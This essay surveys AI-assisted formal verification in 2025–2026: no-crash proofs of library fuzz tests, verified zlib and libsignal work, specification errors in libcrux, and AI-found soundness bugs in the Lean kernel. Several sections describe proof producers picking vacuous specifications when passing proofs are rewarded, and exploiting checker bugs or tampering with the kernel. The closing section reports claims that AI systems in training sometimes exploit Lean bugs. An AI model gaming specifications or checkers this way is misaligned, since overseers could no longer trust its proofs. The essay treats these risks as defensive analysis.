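Software is the easiest of these domains to model, yet for decades few programmers proved anything about it because the proofs took too long to write. The original proof for seL4 took 20 person-years, and *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts it at 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C. CompCert, a C compiler that comes with a proof of correctness, has shorter proofs relative to its code. They are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

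Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (December 2025) that AI was about to change these economics. Language models often make things up, but that does little harm when they write proofs, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model must try again. Kleppmann also expected AI to increase the demand for proofs, since people would rather have a proof that AI-written code is correct than review the code themselves.

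### Benchmarks for code with proofs

The benchmark *AlgoVeri* (2026) divides a verified program into code, specification and proof. Three benchmarks from May 2025, *VERINA* (2025), *CLEVER* (2025) and *VerifyThisBench* (2025), require a model to write all three from a description in ordinary language. Others supply the specification, or both the specification and the code, and the model writes the rest. *P³* (2026) compares eight benchmarks by which parts the model must write. The largest has 12,504 specifications, and the newest takes its tasks from real software libraries instead of textbook exercises.

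*VeriContest* (2026), published in May, shows that models found specifications and proofs much harder to write than code. Its 1,006 problems come from programming competitions and must be solved in Rust with the verifier Verus. The strongest of ten models wrote working code for 97.51 per cent of the problems, a correct specification for 57.16 per cent and a valid proof for 13.82 per cent. It completed all three together for 68 problems, or 6.76 per cent.

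Within six months, people were using newer models to prove properties of software that runs on millions of computers. Part of the difference may be that an agent on a real project can spend days on one proof, using the checker's error messages to correct its mistakes.

### No crash on any input

The largest of these projects started from existing fuzz tests. A *fuzz test* is a small program that passes a string of bytes to a software library. A tool called a fuzzer runs it repeatedly with different bytes, looking for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on open-source libraries. In October 2026, Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem described turning 239 of the tests, from 123 libraries, into theorems for Claude to prove.

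EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that, for every input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. (An assertion is a check that programmers add to stop the program if something they rely on is false.) There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, so a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of them.

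The proofs are about machine code for RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly simple set of instructions. As in Appel and Felty's version of proof-carrying code, the trusted base contains a description of the processor but no compiler. Here the description also covers how Linux responds to the program.

Claude wrote 180 million lines of proofs for Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report on the study, says that a program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 lines per instruction. Proofs this long would have been useless in 1996, when a host had to receive and check a proof before running a packet filter. Their length matters less when a library's developers can check them once,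 on their own computers, and nobody has to read them.

A program that can crash cannot be proved crash-free, but trying to prove it tends to lead to the fault. Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. In libexpat, a library for reading XML files, certain inputs caused writes past the end of a buffer. Other bugs were logic errors.

A library that did nothing with its input would also satisfy the no-crash property, which is one weakness of the property. This matters little for existing code that people use every day, but more for the fixes. A fix that made a library reject every file would remove the crash, and the proof would still succeed. Ordinary tests of the library's intended function would catch this, so the proof works best alongside them.

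Two smaller results in the same study concern what a program does, not just whether it crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used method for compressing data, follows the published standard for the format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that the interpreter follows a formal description of how Python behaves.

### From RISC-V to the computers people use

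The 123-library proofs leave out threads, faulty hardware and *dynamic linking*, in which a program loads shared libraries when it starts. According to the study, most people run the libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them dynamically with glibc, the usual C library on Linux. The proofs instead cover programs built for RISC-V that already contain musl, a simpler C library.

A mistake in a library's C code will often cause problems on every processor, so a proof about the RISC-V version is good evidence about the x86 version. It doesn't prove the x86 version correct, because another compiler can introduce its own mistakes and some libraries contain different code for different processors.

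The security company Zellic and its partner V12 set out to verify x86 binaries directly. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a Lean proof about a complete Linux process on a 64-bit x86 processor. The proof covers the program's execution from when Linux starts it until it exits, including memory allocation, input and output. Leip believes it is the first published proof of this kind for a program that uses glibc. The project had started six weeks earlier, in mid-September.

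Much of the difficulty comes from code that runs before the program's own. Glibc runs about ten times as many distinct instructions during start-up as musl does on RISC-V. One start-up function, which compares two pieces of text, has 14 instructions in musl, including 4 jumps. The version glibc uses on Zellic's processor has 316 instructions, including 45 jumps, because its programmers optimised it for speed.

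The theorem is that every run that reaches the program's main function ends in a specified way. A run may also crash or get stuck during start-up, in which case the theorem limits what the process might have written by then. The first part alone would be true of a program that never reached its main function, but anyone can rule that out by running the program once. The theorem assumes a particular model of processor, a single thread, no outside interference, and a Linux kernel on which memory requests never fail. The program must be statically linked, as in Anthropic's study.

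In November, Google DeepMind proved security properties of libsignal, the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app, as compiled for ARM processors (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026, *AlphaProof Code*). One property is that an attacker who steals a user's current keys still can't read earlier messages. Another is that a conversation can become secure again after such a theft. AI agents wrote 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor description. That is about 250 lines of proof for every trusted line, but the trusted lines are still about ten times as many as in Appel and colleagues' whole system of 2003.

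### Two bugs near a verified zlib

Early in 2026, AI agents built another version of zlib, called lean-zip, in Lean. Lean's chief architect, de Moura, reports that a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving translated zlib from C, passed zlib's test suite and then proved the translation correct. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte, at any compression level, gives back the original.

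The researcher Kiran Gopinathan tested this in April and described the experiment in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on the blog kirancodes.me. Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation, which would have revealed that the code was verified, and gave the rest to a Claude agent. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 hostile files modelled on known attacks on zlib. In almost 106 million runs, it found two bugs but no memory errors in lean-zip's own code.

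One bug was in the code that reads ZIP archives, which no theorems covered. A ZIP file records the size of its contents, and lean-zip used that number without checking it. A 156-byte file could list a size of several exabytes, and the program would try to reserve that much memory and crash. The ordinary unzip program first compares the listed size with the size of the file.

The other bug was in Lean's *runtime*, the C and C++ code that Lean programs need in order to run. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24, with 24 for bookkeeping. If a file's stated size was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wrapped around to 23, so the runtime reserved 23 bytes and then let the program read far more data into them. When Gopinathan wrote, every version of Lean 4 had this bug and a fix was pending. The bug affects programs written in Lean and is separate from errors in the kernel that checks Lean's proofs.

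Gopinathan compares the result with a 2011 study of CompCert, in which testers found bugs in the compiler's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation stages. Both cases fit the pattern Paulson described for systems like seL4.

The round-trip theorem also has a gap that fuzzing wouldn't reveal. It covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, but an attacker can send a file made in some other way. The theorem also doesn't require any compression, since it would hold even if both functions returned their input unchanged. Lean-zip does compress data, as shown by further proofs about the compression method and by zlib's own tests, which it had to pass.

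### The wrong formula in libcrux

Errors in a specification are harder to find than unverified code, because readers can mistake them for correct requirements. A dispute over libcrux, a cryptographic library by the company Cryspen, revealed two such errors. People wrote that specification, but an AI producer could make the same mistakes.

In *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), Symbolic Software, a firm that audits cryptographic software, reported vulnerabilities in libcrux and related libraries. A week later, in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) replied for Cryspen that verified libraries still have bugs, usually in the unverified code around them. Bhargavan said that libcrux was a young library, that its documentation stated which modules the team had verified, and that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Over nine years,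 most of the bugs in HACL*, an older library, had also been in unverified code, specifically small handwritten additions, though the developers had twice had to correct the specification.

The critics' own count partly supports this. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists thirteen vulnerabilities in two of the libraries, nine of them in unverified code. But one of those nine had caused Signal messages to fail to decrypt, and users had no reason to care whether the faulty code was verified. Symbolic Software also complained that Bhargavan's reply did not address the most serious reports, including one about a counter that could return to zero and make the software reuse a number that must never repeat.

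Bhargavan had invited people to look for bugs in the verified code. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* ("CE Labs" is Cryspen) reports three errors in libcrux's implementation of ML-KEM, an encryption standard meant to withstand quantum computers.

The first is a rounding mistake. ML-KEM shortens numbers to d bits and later expands them again. To expand y, the standard multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. A program can round by adding half the divisor before it divides, then dropping the remainder. With d = 4 the divisor is 16, so it should add 8. The specification instead added 1,664, which is half of 3,329 and belongs in the formula for shortening:

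| y | Correct result (add 8) | Specification (add 1,664) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 104 |
| 1 | 208 | 312 |

Symbolic Software says that the specification is wrong for every input at each setting the standard uses. That is slightly too strong, because both formulas turn 0 into 0 when d = 11. They do disagree on every input when d = 4.

The second error is a missing conversion in the encryption formula, which causes the specification to add two lists of numbers written in different forms. The third, in a proof, is the false lemma that numbers of up to 12 bits always fit into a single bit.

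In the first two cases, libcrux's code was right but its specification was wrong. No valid proof could have shown that they matched, so anyone who tried to complete one should have found the errors. According to Symbolic Software, nobody found them because the project's default settings made the checker accept the relevant modules without checking them. A table in the documentation listed those modules as verified. Bhargavan had written that all the code must pass verification again before anyone merges a change, but Symbolic Software found no automated run in the project that turned on the full check. Bhargavan's post predates these three findings and doesn't address them.

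None of the three errors made the encryption itself go wrong, but they undermine the claim that the proofs connect the code to the standard. In *The Verification Facade* (2026), Symbolic Software later criticised the tool that translates Cryspen's Rust code for the checker.

### When the producer writes the specification

The errors in the libcrux specification could have been discovered because the code didn't share them. If a programmer had written the code from the faulty specification, the two would have matched, and the proof would have been valid even though the encryption was wrong. The same can happen when an AI system writes both the specification and the code. Even without making a mistake, the system can choose a specification that is easy to satisfy.

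Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list of numbers, and the AI system writes the specification too. An obvious first attempt is that the output must be in ascending order. The table shows how a useless program could satisfy this and several improved versions when the input is 3, 1, 1:

| Requirement added to those above it | An output that passes |
|---|---|
| The output is in ascending order | An empty list |
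| It is as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| It contains only numbers from the input | 1, 1, 1 |
| It contains every number from the input | 1, 3, 3 |
| It contains each number as many times as the input does | 1, 1, 3 |

Only the last of the five versions describes sorting, but a checker would accept a correct proof for any of them. The proof for the first would be the shortest, because a program could satisfy it by always returning an empty list, which is trivially in order. Rewarding a system for proofs that pass therefore creates an incentive for weak specifications, whether or not the system is trying to deceive.

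An AI system can also avoid proving anything about a program by relying on assumptions that can never all hold. A theorem that begins "for every list shorter than zero" is true of any program, since no such list exists. That flaw is easy to spot, but it is much harder to notice that twelve assumptions spread over several files contradict one another.

A specification can also be too strong. If it requires that no number appear twice in the output, no program can meet it for the input 3, 1, 1. This mistake is safer because the proof fails and somebody has to find out why.

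As proofs become easier to produce, more of the work goes into the specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, make this point about a developer at Anthropic who had Claude formalise one of the company's software packages and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They think the bugs are real and the method is excellent for finding more, but they don't think such a run shows that the code is correct. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is also optimistic about the technology, but is no longer much reassured to hear that a system is "formally verified", because people mean so many different things by the term.

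### Testing a specification

The simplest way to test a specification is to try it on examples. It should accept outputs known to be right and reject outputs known to be wrong. In the table above, the wrong output 1, 3, 3 exposes the flaw in the fourth version, but the empty list and 0, 0, 0 would not. *VeriContest* supplies both kinds of example with each problem. Their usefulness is limited by how well the person choosing the wrong outputs can anticipate what a bad program might do.

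Another approach is to take the specification from something that existed before the AI system started. Anthropic and Theorem used fuzz tests that people had written to find bugs, which left Claude little room to choose an easier target. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* starts from the published standard for each algorithm. The standard is translated into a formal specification and the Rust code into a mathematical model, and AI agents then help prove that the model matches the specification. Translating the standard can still go wrong, as it did in libcrux.

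Python has no such standard. It has a manual, but in practice the language is whatever CPython, its main interpreter, does, so a formal description of Python has to be tested against CPython. To test the interpreter in the 123-library study, Anthropic and Theorem generated more than 1.7 million random programs and compared its results with CPython's. The results matched in 99.95 per cent of cases, and the remaining 850 or so turned out to be known edge cases. This is strong evidence about programs like the random ones, but programs that people write to cause trouble may be quite different.

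In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) tested before proving anything. They had Claude Opus 5.5 copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line. One function calculates how many numbers are in a range, given its start, limit and step. For a range from 0 up to 10 in steps of 3, it computes 1 + (10 − 1 − 0) ÷ 3 = 4, since the range contains 0, 3, 6 and 9. Even for this simple function, the copy has to imitate how C's arithmetic wraps around at 2⁶⁴, or a theorem about the copy might not hold for Python.

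Each copy then had to match real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, and a second agent had to approve it. By November, 4,071 functions had passed, and the project had covered 16 per cent of CPython. These tests can't reveal bugs in CPython itself, because a perfect copy reproduces them. Writing the proofs can reveal them, because the author has to work out what happens in every odd case, such as a dictionary that changes while the program is searching it. The proofs led to 418 bug reports. Most of the bugs are small, but about 55 can make ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

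A second agent that runs on the same model as the first is a limited safeguard, because it may misread the code in the same way. The alternative is for people to read the specification. Succinct, a company that builds cryptographic proof systems, tried this with its own mathematics. Its *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that Claude could produce the proofs with little supervision, but that the definitions and statements people had to trust were harder to write than the proofs. Comparing each theorem from the original paper with its Lean version, piece by piece, helped. The exercise also showed that one of the company's protocols had a slightly weaker secrecy property than the paper claimed, a mistake in 30 pages of dense mathematics.

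Google DeepMind divides the job in the same way in its work on Signal. A person guides the agent that writes the specification, and the agents that write the proofs have to prove the approved version and can't substitute an easier one. This approach requires someone to examine the trusted lines more carefully than anyone needs to examine the other 6.5 million.

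## AI systems find errors in proof checkers, and the checkers are proved correct

Nobody will read 180 million lines of Rocq or 6.5 million lines of Lean, so anyone who relies on those proofs relies on the kernels that checked them. In 2026 people began using AI systems to look for bugs in kernels. Hales had reported three to five bugs in each leading system over 15 to 20 years, and one such search of Rocq found more than that.

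The usual way to show that a kernel is unsound is to make it accept a proof of *False*, a statement that has no proof if the logic is consistent. Every statement follows from *False*, so a producer who can make a kernel accept a proof of *False* can make it accept a proof of any statement.

In March 2026 Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6, with hints from experts, to look for errors in several kernels. Claude found seven proofs of False in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. It also found two in nanoda and one in lean4lean, which are independent checkers for Lean proofs. De Moura, Lean's chief architect, replied that independent kernels protect one another, because a proof that exploits an error in one fails on the next.

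### How two flawed checkers can be safe together

De Moura's argument is stronger than it may look, because a user who requires approval from two checkers can be safe even if both are unsound. Suppose two programs check certificates for the false claim that 8,053, a prime, is composite. The first doesn't require factors greater than 1, so it accepts "1 × 8,053". The second requires them but compares only the last two digits of the product, so it accepts "3 × 51", which equals 153. No certificate passes both programs, because it would need two factors greater than 1 with a product of exactly 8,053.

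Whether this works depends on the errors, because a single bad certificate can pass both programs even if their bugs are unrelated. Suppose the claim is that 8,051 and 8,053 are both composite. One program has a bug that makes it skip everything after the first number, and the other still compares only the last two digits. The certificate "83 × 97 and 3 × 51" passes both checks. The first program never checks "3 × 51", and the second accepts it because the product, 153, ends in the same two digits as 8,053.

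### The Collatz "disproof"

In July somebody did this to Lean. Patrick Hulin had found a different error in the official kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers had fixed it three days earlier. According to Lean's release notes of 22 July 2026, exploiting that error required running hostile code in the same process as the kernel, and such code could already get a bad proof accepted in more direct ways.

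The next error was more serious. The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, the sequence is 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the conjecture is false. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old copy of nanoda.

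The proof was invalid. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan, who had found the bug in Lean's runtime in April, reduced the proof to a small proof of False and reported the error. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that each of the two checkers was missing a different check.

The error in the official kernel concerned *inductive types*, which a user defines by listing the ways to build their values. A family tree, for example, consists of a person and a list of smaller family trees. Lean calls this type *nested* because the smaller trees are in a list. To handle it, the kernel constructs an extra type to stand for "list of family trees". Some containers also take a parameter that has no effect on what they store. The kernel dropped such parameters when it constructed the extra type, so it never checked what the producer had supplied for them.

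| Checker | The missing check | The fix |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | Whether an unused parameter of a nested type makes sense | Developers pushed it one hour after Gopinathan's report |
| nanoda | Whether an expression that reads part of a record names the right type of record | In place a week before that report, after Jeremy Chen had found the error |
| lean4lean | The same as in the official kernel | The postmortem gives no time |

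Kumar's proof contained an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted, and the expression was in the place that the official kernel didn't check. Lean's *frontend*, which reads what users type, would have caught the expression, but Lean also lets programs send definitions directly to the kernel.

This was partly a publicity stunt. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Kumar used the error to promote a company whose product relies on Candle, a proof checker that Kumar co-wrote and that has been proved correct. Anyone who reviewed the Collatz proof, including Claude, could see that it was a cheat.

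### What is left of the argument from independence

De Moura says that checking with a second kernel still works, because getting the proof past both kernels took two distinct bugs. He adds that users need current versions of both, and Lean's release notes of 28 July 2026 include the same advice. An up-to-date version of nanoda would have rejected the proof.

That defence is fair, but the case shows that a second kernel, like a second world model, protects less against a producer that searches for errors than against accidents. Such a producer has to find an error in each kernel, which is about twice the work of finding one, and then combine the two errors in a single proof. Combining them was impossible with 8,053 alone but easy with two numbers.

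The two errors may also have been found for the same reason. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's error. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean at the Lean FRO, which develops it, suggested that models had become good enough to find this kind of bug. If so, models can find errors in every kernel at about the same time, however different the programs are.

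Lean4lean did not help because its code for inductive types is a translation of the official kernel's, and programs that share a design can share its mistakes even when they are written in different languages.

### Too much in the kernel?

Paulson (2026) argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that systems like Lean and Rocq build too many features into the kernel, the part that users have to trust. Several of Rocq's soundness errors, for example, came from kernel code for pattern matching in recursive functions.

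Isabelle and the HOL systems start from a few basic principles and construct everything else. To define family trees, for example, a programmer writes down the operation that builds new trees from a set of existing ones, then takes the smallest set to which the operation adds nothing new. Recursive functions take even more work, and Paulson compares the whole process to breaking rocks. But a programmer who makes a mistake in the construction can't create a false theorem, because the kernel still checks every step. Paulson admits that Isabelle has had soundness errors too, and he recommends HOL Light, HOL4 or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, for users whose main concern is soundness.

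Paulson also argues that storing complete proofs so that an independent program can check them isn't worth the memory. The LCF design had made stored proofs unnecessary half a century earlier, and Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. In the Collatz case, the independent checker nanoda missed the error too.

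Two days later, de Moura had a partial answer. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had helped the Lean team search the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity. They found more programming mistakes, and nanoda caught every one. This shows that a second kernel can reject proofs that the first wrongly accepts, though the team was looking for these errors and nobody had published a false theorem that relied on them.

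The Lean developers have moved some way towards Paulson's position on what the kernel should contain. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) thinks that people exaggerated their doubts about the theory of nested types, and blames the complicated bookkeeping needed to implement it. But a kernel without nested types wouldn't need that bookkeeping. In August, Breitner released a tool that constructs every kind of inductive type in Lean from five basic types and proves that the results behave as they should. Paulson had wondered why logics like Lean's could not do this. The developers are also simplifying the logic to make checkers easier to write.

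### A summer of kernel errors

Lean's release notes of 10 August 2026 list twelve changes to the kernel. Five of them fix soundness errors, and another fixes a possible one. The rest correct mistakes that no one knows how to exploit, or add checks as a precaution. The notes also record which of the errors could affect a user who had exported the proof and checked it separately with the official kernel:

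| Kind of soundness error | Did it survive export? |
|---|---|
| The kernel accepted a value containing a variable that nothing had introduced | No |
| It didn't check an unused parameter of a nested type (the Collatz error) | Yes |
| It mishandled Lean's system for dividing code into modules | No |
| It didn't recognise that some types might be statements | Yes |
| A name chosen by the user could clash with one the kernel made up for itself | No |

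On 24 August, de Moura published a second postmortem about the hunt for soundness errors. By October, de Moura judged in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in software, including Lean's kernel.

### Separating the proof from the producer's code

Three of the five errors did not survive export because exporting separates the proof from the program that made it. Besides proofs, a Lean file can define new notation and contain programs that run while Lean reads the file. Mathematicians use these features to write formulas in familiar ways and to automate parts of proofs. A hostile producer could use them to change what the word "theorem" does, interfere with the kernel's memory, or replace the user's copy of Lean. The check marks that Lean shows beside a theorem would then be little evidence that it had been proved.

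The recommended tool for proofs from untrusted sources is called *comparator*. It works roughly like this:

1. The user supplies a file with the statement that the producer is supposed to prove.
2. Lean runs the producer's file in a *sandbox*, which keeps it away from the rest of the computer.
3. An export program writes out the resulting definitions and proofs as plain data.
4. Comparator checks that the exported theorem matches the user's statement.
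5. A kernel running as a separate program checks the exported proof.

The exported file contains no code that the receiving computer will run, so it can't tamper with the kernel. It can still contain a false proof, which is how the Collatz error got through.

Some people suggested preventing programs from sending definitions directly to the kernel. De Moura replied that this would not help, since an attacker could write Lean's compiled files by hand or change them in memory. The kernel itself has to reject bad definitions, wherever they come from. Stored proofs let a user run the kernel where the producer's code can't reach it. De Moura counts this among their main advantages, and it is a better argument for them than the one Paulson attacked. Even a user with only one kernel benefits from this isolation.

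Lean's official guidance distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may be written to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It classifies unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious and recommends comparator for them.

Not everyone follows this advice. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 per cent of them with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that AI-generated Lean code needs extra tests before anyone can rely on it, and that nobody had yet run them systematically on OpenAI's collection. OpenAI had already retracted three of the papers, none with Lean code, because of a sign error.

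Since October, users have been able to check a project with one command, which exports it inside a sandbox and rechecks it with the official kernel. The "paranoid" option also runs four more kernels and a version of the official one that stops, instead of silently giving a wrong answer, if something corrupts its memory.

### Thirty-six checkers and one shared mistake

The developers also encouraged people to write more kernels. The Lean Kernel Arena is a public website that runs each kernel on the same valid and invalid proofs. It ranks them first by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid ones they reject, and then by speed. A kernel may decline a test without penalty if it lacks a feature the test requires.

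By late November the arena had 36 entries, written in languages including Rust, Haskell, Fortran, COBOL, the Ethereum blockchain's language Solidity and even the typesetting language TeX. Nine of them accepted at least one of the 97 invalid proofs in the test collection. Six accepted the same invalid proof, and their names suggest that they came from four separate projects.

Shared mistakes like this weaken the argument from independence, because programmers who work from the same idea of Lean's logic can overlook the same case. But a shared mistake is harmful only if the user's other kernels make it too, and 28 entries rejected this proof. Once an invalid proof is in the collection, developers of later kernels can also test against it. As with BCF's checker in Linux, though, the collection reveals only errors that somebody has thought of an example for.

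### A checker that justified every step

Breitner wanted a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem, which would be better than more programs and more tests. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean was meant to become one. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) describes it as the first complete checker for the current version of Lean apart from the official one, and reports that it runs 20 to 50 per cent slower than the official one. Carneiro wrote it in Lean so that he could prove theorems about it. The work had already revealed one soundness error in Lean, but the proof was unfinished, and inductive types were among the missing parts. De Moura thinks that anyone completing that part would have found the Collatz error.

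Breitner didn't want to wait, and on 30 July asked Claude to build a different kind of program. It would justify each step as it checked a proof, rather than come with a general proof of its correctness, much as translation validation checks each run of a compiler. The justifications would use set theory, in a small LCF-style system inside the checker. Every Lean expression would stand for a set. If the checker simplified one expression to another, it also had to prove that both stood for the same set. If it inferred an expression's type, it had to prove that the expression's set was a member of the type's set.

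After a few weeks this program could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, but it was too slow for practical use. Writing out the set theory took a lot of bookkeeping, and some steps needed extra work only for the justification. For example, before the checker could replace "the function that adds 1, applied to 3" with "3 + 1", it had to confirm that the first part stood for a function and that 3 was a permitted input. Breitner called this the certification tax and gave up on the approach. The tool for constructing inductive types was a by-product of this attempt.

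### Con-leche

The next program was con-leche, the first kernel written in Lean with a proof that it is consistent. According to de Moura, Claude wrote both the program and the proof under heavy supervision by Breitner. The theorem is that every *environment* con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. An environment is everything in a Lean project that the kernel has accepted, including definitions, axioms and theorems. A *model* interprets each expression as a set, so that Lean's rules become facts about sets.

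In the model, a true statement stands for a set with one element, and a false statement stands for the empty set. A proof of a statement must be an element of its set. As in Automath, proofs of "if P then Q" are functions, so the set for that statement contains the functions from P's set to Q's set:

| P | Q | Functions from P's set to Q's set | "If P then Q" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | One | True |
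| True | False | None, because the element of P's set has nowhere to go | False |
| False | True | One, which has nothing to do | True |
| False | False | One, which has nothing to do | True |

This is the usual meaning of "if … then" in logic, and it comes out of counting functions. The theorem then rules out a proof of False in three steps:

1. Suppose that con-leche accepts an environment containing a proof of False.
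2. That environment has a model, in which the proof is an element of the set for False.
3. The set for False is empty, so no such proof can exist.

The theorem covers the checker's algorithm and the logic together, so it excludes both programming mistakes like those of the summer and any contradiction in Lean's rules as con-leche applies them. It doesn't guarantee that con-leche accepts every valid proof. In the arena, con-leche accepted none of the 97 invalid proofs and rejected none of the 150 valid ones, but it gave no verdict on three invalid proofs and six valid ones.

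Con-leche is also fast. De Moura reported in October that it needed 69% as many instructions as the official kernel to check all of Mathlib, and about 100 seconds with eight threads. By late November, according to the arena's calculations from instruction counts, it needed 17 minutes of processor time and the official kernel 34. The fastest kernel in the arena, which is unverified, took 63 seconds. Keel, the verified checker for Linux, had also been faster than the program it replaced.

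Checking speed matters because formal proof projects are growing. Mathlib has 2.5 million lines, and Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has more than 13 million. A project on a theorem in information theory has more than 50 million, and people have proposed libraries of over a billion. De Moura warns that the current method of exporting and rechecking everything won't work at that scale. The developers want a more compact export format and kernels that recheck only what has changed.

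When the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, con-leche was one of the programs that the Lean community used to check it.

### Who checks the checker's proof?

Claude, an untrusted producer, wrote the proof about con-leche, and Lean's official kernel checked it. Errors in that kernel had made con-leche necessary, so the proof could in principle contain an error that the kernel missed.

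The risk is limited because the concern is one fixed proof, which anybody can check with other kernels, rather than an error that any future proof might exploit. The official kernel and nanoda both pass the arena's con-leche test. Con-leche passes it too, but a checker's approval of itself is like a storyteller's assurance that his own story is true, which de Bruijn warned against. People also have to read the theorem about con-leche and decide whether its definitions describe Lean's logic correctly. Arthur Adjedj, one of the developers, is working on simpler kernels, partly to make this reading easier.

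A second difficulty would remain even if every kernel were free of bugs. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved, in his second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent system of axioms that includes basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. If con-leche can check everything in Lean's logic, a proof in Lean without further assumptions that con-leche is consistent would amount to Lean proving its own consistency. The proof therefore has to assume something that Lean can't prove, and it assumes that the set theory used for the model is consistent.

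That theory is stronger than the standard axioms of set theory because it also requires certain very large infinite sets to exist. Mathematicians have studied such theories for decades without finding a contradiction, which is good evidence that they are consistent but not a proof. A proof without the assumption would be no better, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency.

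### Compilers, strings and hardware

The theorem about con-leche describes a program written in Lean, but the computer runs machine code that a compiler has made from it. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed in a 1984 lecture how little anyone can learn about that machine code by reading the source:

1. An attacker changes a compiler so that, when it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password.
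2. The attacker makes another change, so that when the compiler compiles a new version of itself, it adds both changes to the new version.
3. The attacker compiles the compiler once and then deletes both changes from its source code.

The source code of the compiler and of the password program now looks normal, but every new compiler made with the old one still adds the secret password. The same trick could make a proof checker accept any proof that contains a secret mark, and proving theorems about the checker's source wouldn't reveal it.

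The translation from Lean to machine code can also go wrong by accident. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in September 2026, describes an error the company found while trying out a way to review code with GPT-5.6. Lean can evaluate an expression by following its logical definition or, much faster, by running compiled code. The two methods gave different results for one function that extracts part of a text. If the requested position was far beyond the end of the text, the definition gave an empty text and the compiled code gave the whole text. A user who combined the two results could prove that an empty text isn't empty, and from that contradiction prove Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

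The kernel wasn't at fault. A proof that relies on compiled code contains an extra axiom marking that reliance, and anyone who asks Lean to list the theorem's axioms will see it. By the theorem about con-leche, that kernel can't accept an environment with this particular axiom, because no model satisfies it. But some useful results rely on compiled code, including Szeider's theorem about convex hexagons. The more dangerous part of the problem was an error in how the compiled code used memory, and the Lean team merged a fix about three hours after Trail of Bits reported it. Another contributor removed the remaining disagreement within five days.

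To depend less on Lean's compiler, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. Breitner then used Aeneas, a tool for using Lean to prove things about Rust programs, to prove that the translation, called con-ron, follows con-leche's algorithm. De Moura argues that the most likely remaining errors are in Lean's compiler or runtime, and that the same error is very unlikely to exist in Rust's. A false proof would have to get past both programs. In the arena, con-ron also takes little more than half as long as con-leche to check Mathlib. Another entry, con-agua, avoids both compilers because its author wrote it in assembly language.

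The argument from independence is stronger here than in the Collatz case, where one invalid proof had to pass two checking algorithms and both algorithms were wrong. Con-leche and con-ron share an algorithm that has been proved correct, so a producer would need to find errors in two compilers or runtimes and trigger both with one file. A third verified kernel may follow, since de Moura expects the proof about lean4lean within months. Breitner has heard rumours that AI has already completed the theoretical part of that proof.

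All of these programs may still run on the same processor. The LessWrong essay mentions Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads some parts of a memory chip so often that bits change in neighbouring parts. No proof about a checker's code rules that out. Users can run the checkers on different kinds of computers, as Pollack recommended in 1997.

### Whether AI systems cheat without being asked

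In the cases so far, people asked for the attacks. Stérin, Hulin and the Lean team were looking for errors, and Kumar published one to make a point. It is less clear whether an AI system told to prove a theorem will look for an error in the checker instead.

De Moura says that AI systems in training sometimes try to exploit bugs in Lean. Breitner calls the concern theoretical and has never seen an AI agent try this unless someone explicitly asked it to, only publicity stunts in which people made it look that way. Both accounts may be true, because AI companies train their models in private, and a developer who sees only the finished models could easily miss attempts made during training.

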